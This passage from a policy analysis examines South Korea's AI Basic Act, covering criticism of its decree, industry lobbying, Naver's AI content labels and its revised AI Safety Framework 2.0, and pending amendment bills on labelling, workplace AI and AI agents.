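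Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, a report for the newspaper Hankyung, described three main criticisms. First, the government had added no new areas to the high-impact list, which generally left out surveillance technology that does not directly threaten life or physical safety, such as the robotic patrol dogs at a Hyundai Steel plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. Second, hospitals, employers and banks that use AI on patients, job applicants and borrowers counted only as "users", so they did not even have to explain how they used it. Third, the government was delaying the fines.

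Privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min was similarly dismissive of the September draft in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

On 21 December the Human Rights Commission recommended, among other things, protections for people affected by high-impact AI, ten years of record-keeping instead of five, and a threshold of 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 for the safety duties. Fifteen Korean civil society organisations backed the recommendations eight days later in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. They accused MSIT of relaxing companies' responsibilities beyond what the Act allowed. The final decree kept the five years and the 10^26 threshold.

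"Virtually non-existent" is an exaggeration, because the duties apply and MSIT can still step in when the harm is serious. The complaint about scope matters more than the one about fines, because a hospital or employer that counts as a user will still have no duties under the Act after the grace period ends.

### What lobbying can explain

The table sets K-Internet's requests beside the results and lists others who pressed for similar changes.

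| K-Internet's request | Result | Others who pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the duties by two to three years | Refused, but MSIT deferred fines for at least a year | Hwang and co-sponsors |
| Clarify "high-impact" | Partly met through factors, guidelines and a confirmation procedure | AI law scholars, CCIA, the Human Rights Commission |
| Exceptions to labelling | Largely met | CCIA, on transparency generally |
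| Limits on investigations after complaints | Met through new exceptions, then a general pause | Park Jun-tae, Hwang |
| More support for companies | MSIT promised advice and help with the cost of certification and impact assessments | Naver, on chips and staff |

Pressure from the industry as a whole clearly made a difference. Seungmin Helen Lee links the grace period to companies' calls for more time, a lawmaker's proposal to delay the Act until January 2029, and the EU's delays. The government was probably also responding to the industry's fear of false reports when it adopted the rule against investigating self-interested complaints, since the rule closely matches that concern.

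K-Internet's contribution to the concessions is much harder to estimate. On the day Park testified, the Korean AI Law Society, a group of specialists, set up a committee of 65 experts to study amendments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. The US trade association CCIA objected to some of the same provisions in October. At the audit, Hwang cited the US think tank ITIF, not K-Internet.

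The government might have softened some of the rules without any of them. In March 2025 a senior MSIT official said the ministry had wanted the law passed quickly and had always meant to fix it later by decree or amendment. The case for crediting Naver is even weaker, because no public document shows what it asked K-Internet to seek or whether it lobbied MSIT separately on the decree.

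## What has Naver done and said since the Act took effect?

Naver has tightened its policy on AI-made content and rewritten its voluntary safety rules, which now use the Act's high-impact category. It has said very little in public about how the law should change, although lawmakers have proposed several bills that would affect Naver's duties and MSIT is preparing a revision.

### Labels on blogs, cafes and Clips

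In late 2025, before the Act took effect, Naver introduced a label for AI-generated content on its blogs, cafes (online communities) and Clips (short videos), according to BizHankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*. It scheduled a stricter policy on AI-based content for 7 February 2026, 16 days after the Act took effect.

Some of this labeling goes beyond what the Act requires. When a blogger posts a picture made with ChatGPT, neither the blogger nor Naver has to label it. Article 31 does cover what Naver's own AI produces for the public, but labels on users' posts don't show whether Naver complies with it.

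On the day the Act took effect, Asia Business Daily's *"We Complied"* reported that Kakao was putting a visible "kanana" mark on videos its AI made from users' photos, and that Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom were putting visible marks on AI images. The article mentions Naver only as a member of C2PA, an international consortium with a standard for invisible marks. Membership alone does not show which Naver services use such marks.

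### From model safety to service safety

Naver's larger step was to issue ASF 2.0, the new version of its safety framework, on 7 July 2026. The original *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covered two dangers, loss of control and misuse.

Naver defined loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species". It planned to assess its most advanced systems for this risk every three months, and whenever a system's capability had grown sixfold, using training compute as a rough measure of capability.

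Naver assessed the risk of misuse by a system's purpose and its need for safety measures. It would hold back a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards until it had reduced the risk. It would release a system for a special field, such as developing biochemical substances, only to qualified users, or not at all if the system also had a high need for safeguards.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) moves the focus from models to services. Naver says it revised the framework because the AI Basic Act has come into force, the company is adding AI to more of its services, and those services increasingly combine several models, including some from other companies. It argues that checking a model alone is not enough because the same model can carry different risks in different services.

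Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy lead, named the same three reasons at a forum on AI safety in Seoul, as Park Seo-rin (2026) reported in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장* ("Extending the concept to user protection"). This appears to be the clearest public remark on the Act by a serving Naver employee since January. Song treated the law as one of the changes Naver had to respond to and neither criticised nor praised it.

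The new framework has a grid of nine types of risk, which combines three groups Naver wants to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Service teams start from this grid when they decide which risks to review. Naver gives no examples, but for its AI Shopping Agent, one risk might be that users end up with a purchase they did not want, and another might be that the agent unfairly ignores some sellers.

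### How Naver's matrix compares with the Act's test

Naver then rates each service with an "impact assessment matrix", which determines what it does before and after launch.

| Type of service | Naver's rating | What Naver says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Set up suitable safety measures in advance |
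| General domain, broad use or high expected impact | Notable risk | Set up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Set up basic measures, then respond to problems after launch |

The "special domain" consists of areas that use high-impact AI, as the Act defines it. The matrix therefore resembles the Act's two-step test, which is based first on the area of use and then on how serious the effect is. The special domain is most naturally read as the Act's list of ten areas, and a high-risk service as roughly what the Act calls high-impact AI.

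The wording could also mean that Naver first finds a service to be high-impact under the Act and then assesses again whether its impact is high. A service with Article 34 duties could then be rated only "notable". The duties would still apply, because Naver's rating has no legal effect.

The matrix goes further than the Act in two respects. Naver says it will assess the impact of every high-risk service before launch, while Article 35 only asks firms to make efforts to do so. The matrix also covers services outside the ten areas. For example, a generative search answer would probably rate as a notable risk because so many people use search, although the Act requires little more than transparency for it. According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November that some other companies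 were considering a similar approach, with a separate "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

In other respects Naver's framework is narrower:

- Its three values do not include privacy, while an assessment under Article 35 concerns fundamental rights in general. A separate data protection law applies to Naver in any case.
- The matrix has no criterion for how far a human makes the decision, which often determines whether AI is high-impact under the Act.
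- Naver promises an easily recognisable notice on realistic AI output when users might be misled or harmed. The Act requires one whenever the output is hard to tell from the real thing.

The matrix also doesn't settle the difficult case of CareCall, because it raises the same questions for Naver as the Act's test does. Naver has not published a rating for the service.

### The review process and its limits

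Naver applies the framework through a review process called CHEC 2.0. The original CHEC, from 2022, was a consultation on the ethics of AI services. The new version also covers safety, and it extends from planning through checks after launch. Service teams carry it out with guidance from the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026 under its chief responsibility officer. The board's risk management committee makes the final decisions.

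Park says Naver used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab, a search service launched in June 2026, at every stage from design to launch. Naver must therefore have been using the process before it published the framework in July. But Park gives no findings from the review, so readers cannot judge whether it changed the product.

Under its framework, Naver does not promise to publish its impact assessments, and it sets no measurable standard that a service must meet before launch. Nobody outside the company can enforce the framework or fine Naver for ignoring it. By contrast, MSIT can demand the documents that Article 34 of the Act requires.

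Naver can also change its rules at any time, and has already done so. Version 2.0 contains no three-month assessments and no commitment to hold back a system until the risk has fallen. Naver doesn't explain whether the old assessments continue separately. Biochemical development, the original example of a special field, is not one of the Act's ten areas. The new grid could still cover it as a danger to life, but Version 2.0 omits the earlier promise to restrict such systems to qualified users.

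The new focus makes sense because most people use Naver's AI inside a service, and the old version did little to address ordinary consumer harm. But Naver could have added rules for services and kept the old commitments for its most capable models.

### Who is revising the Act

In late March 2026 MSIT set up a research group of about 50 people to propose improvements to the law. The group has three sections: one for academics and legal specialists, one for industry, and one for civil society. ZDNet Korea reported that a smaller team began turning the group's conclusions into legal text in September. The section heads sit on this team because written minutes could not fully convey what members had meant. The National Information Society Agency, a state body, does the practical work. Where members disagree sharply, the draft may include two or more versions of an article.

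MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026, after consulting other government bodies. It is unclear whether Naver or K-Internet takes part. The industry section would be the obvious place for them, but its membership list does not seem to be public.

Companies' questions to MSIT's support desk suggest that the rules on transparency and high-impact AI most need clarifying. Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* ("Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act") that the desk had received 461 online requests for advice by late September, of which 212 (46%) were about transparency and 117 (25%) were about whether a firm's AI was high-impact. One complaint was that a hidden mark saves a firm little trouble if it must also add a notice. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wanted the criteria for a "significant impact" set out in the Act or another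 binding rule, so that firms could predict the result.

### Four proposals that would affect Naver

Without waiting for the ministry, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels"). Four proposals are especially relevant to Naver, which does not seem to have commented publicly on any of them.

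A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party would split the labelling duty, requiring developers to add machine-readable marks and service providers to add marks that users can recognise. This makes technical sense, because the company that builds a model is best placed to put a machine-readable mark in its output. The split would also simplify Naver's duties when it only supplies a model or only runs a service on another firm's model. But when Naver both builds the model and runs the service, it might have to add both kinds of mark, whereas it can now choose between them. Whether the bill would reduce Naver's work overall depends on how the final text treats companies that do both.

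**Exempting simple editing.** Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party proposed dropping the AI label when AI only helps with editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. This would help Naver wherever it offers such tools to users who post photos and videos. Colour correction is easy to exempt, but a generated background can mislead viewers about where someone was, so the exemption would need a limit for realistic scenes.

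The Act's list of high-impact AI already covers hiring. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants to add AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation or personnel management, including for people who work without a regular employment contract. Under this change, Naver could face the Article 34 duties if it sold AI for these purposes.

Naver's position under the Act would be less clear if it used AI only to manage its own staff. Kang pointed out that a bank that screens loans with its own AI could similarly argue that the Act doesn't apply because it provides customers with a loan, not AI. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out.

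**Setting duties for AI agents.** Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. A bill from Kim Hyun, one of the lawmakers who visited Naver in February 2025, would require businesses to limit in advance what an agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The bill would apply most directly to services like Naver's AI Shopping Agent. In ASF 2.0, Naver acknowledges that agents bring new risks and says it will examine which risks it needs to define, but it sets no specific limits on what agents may do.

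Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said at the November seminar that if a human checks an agent's work only after it has finished, the harm may already have happened, but if a human must approve every step, the agent saves little work. Jeong suggested deciding beforehand which actions need approval. A shopping agent, for example, could search freely but need confirmation before paying. Jeong also wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and advised lawmakers to assess the costs and benefits of any new rule first.

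A bill from Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party would state that firms may use non-personal data for AI training, rather than add or adjust duties. An amendment on training data that passed in October 2026 requires data built through government projects to be available on AI Hub, a public data platform, according to Newspim. Both measures could make it easier for Naver to train models.

### What big business asked for in October

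On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby group for large companies, announced that it had sent MSIT 19 requests based on its members' opinions. Several would affect Naver, but the requests are not evidence of its view because Busan Ilbo, a regional newspaper, did not name the firms behind them.

The Federation wants lighter treatment for AI that companies use only internally, unless it is high-impact. It also wants to divide duties between developers and service providers. For example, a firm that turns another's general-purpose AI into a high-impact service would have to manage the risk. That would protect Naver as a supplier of models. In return, developers would have to give service providers information about risk management and user protection, which the present rules only require them to try to do. This private exchange would replace the duty to publish such information,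 so the public would see less.

The Federation also wants to narrow the definition of generative AI to systems meant to create things like text, pictures and video, because it fears that the current wording also covers systems that produce scores or recommendations. Naver would have an interest in this change if the broad reading applied to product recommendations in its shopping business.

The Federation also complained that two official notices on how to comply were still missing. MSIT had published a draft on high-impact AI in March and one on high-performance AI in July, but had finalised neither. The complaint is reasonable because the duties already apply to firms.

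### The November decision and the grace period

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. Ha Jung-woo, the former Naver executive who is now the committee's standing vice-chair, led the meeting. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in AI bills. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* ("AI legislation: amend existing laws first").

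The committee wants clearer rules for companies rather than more rules. It made an exception for misuse of AI that threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights and that existing law cannot deal with. It also left room for separate laws on defence, national security and AI data centres.

Cho reported that Ha said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. In 2024, while at Naver, Ha had wanted lawmakers to focus on narrower laws instead of a comprehensive one. He may not have changed his mind, since the comprehensive law now exists and he speaks for the government. His statement is also not evidence of Naver's current position.

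The decision seems to favour the labelling split and the editing exemption over new duties for workplace AI or agents. But it guides ministries and does not bind lawmakers.

The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. MSIT left open an extension when the Act took effect, partly because of the EU's timetable, and does not seem to have announced an end date. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, but its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Companies need to draw an 'AI map'"). If MSIT followed the same pattern, it would extend the grace period for high-impact AI but start enforcing the labelling rules, which apply to far more of Naver's services.
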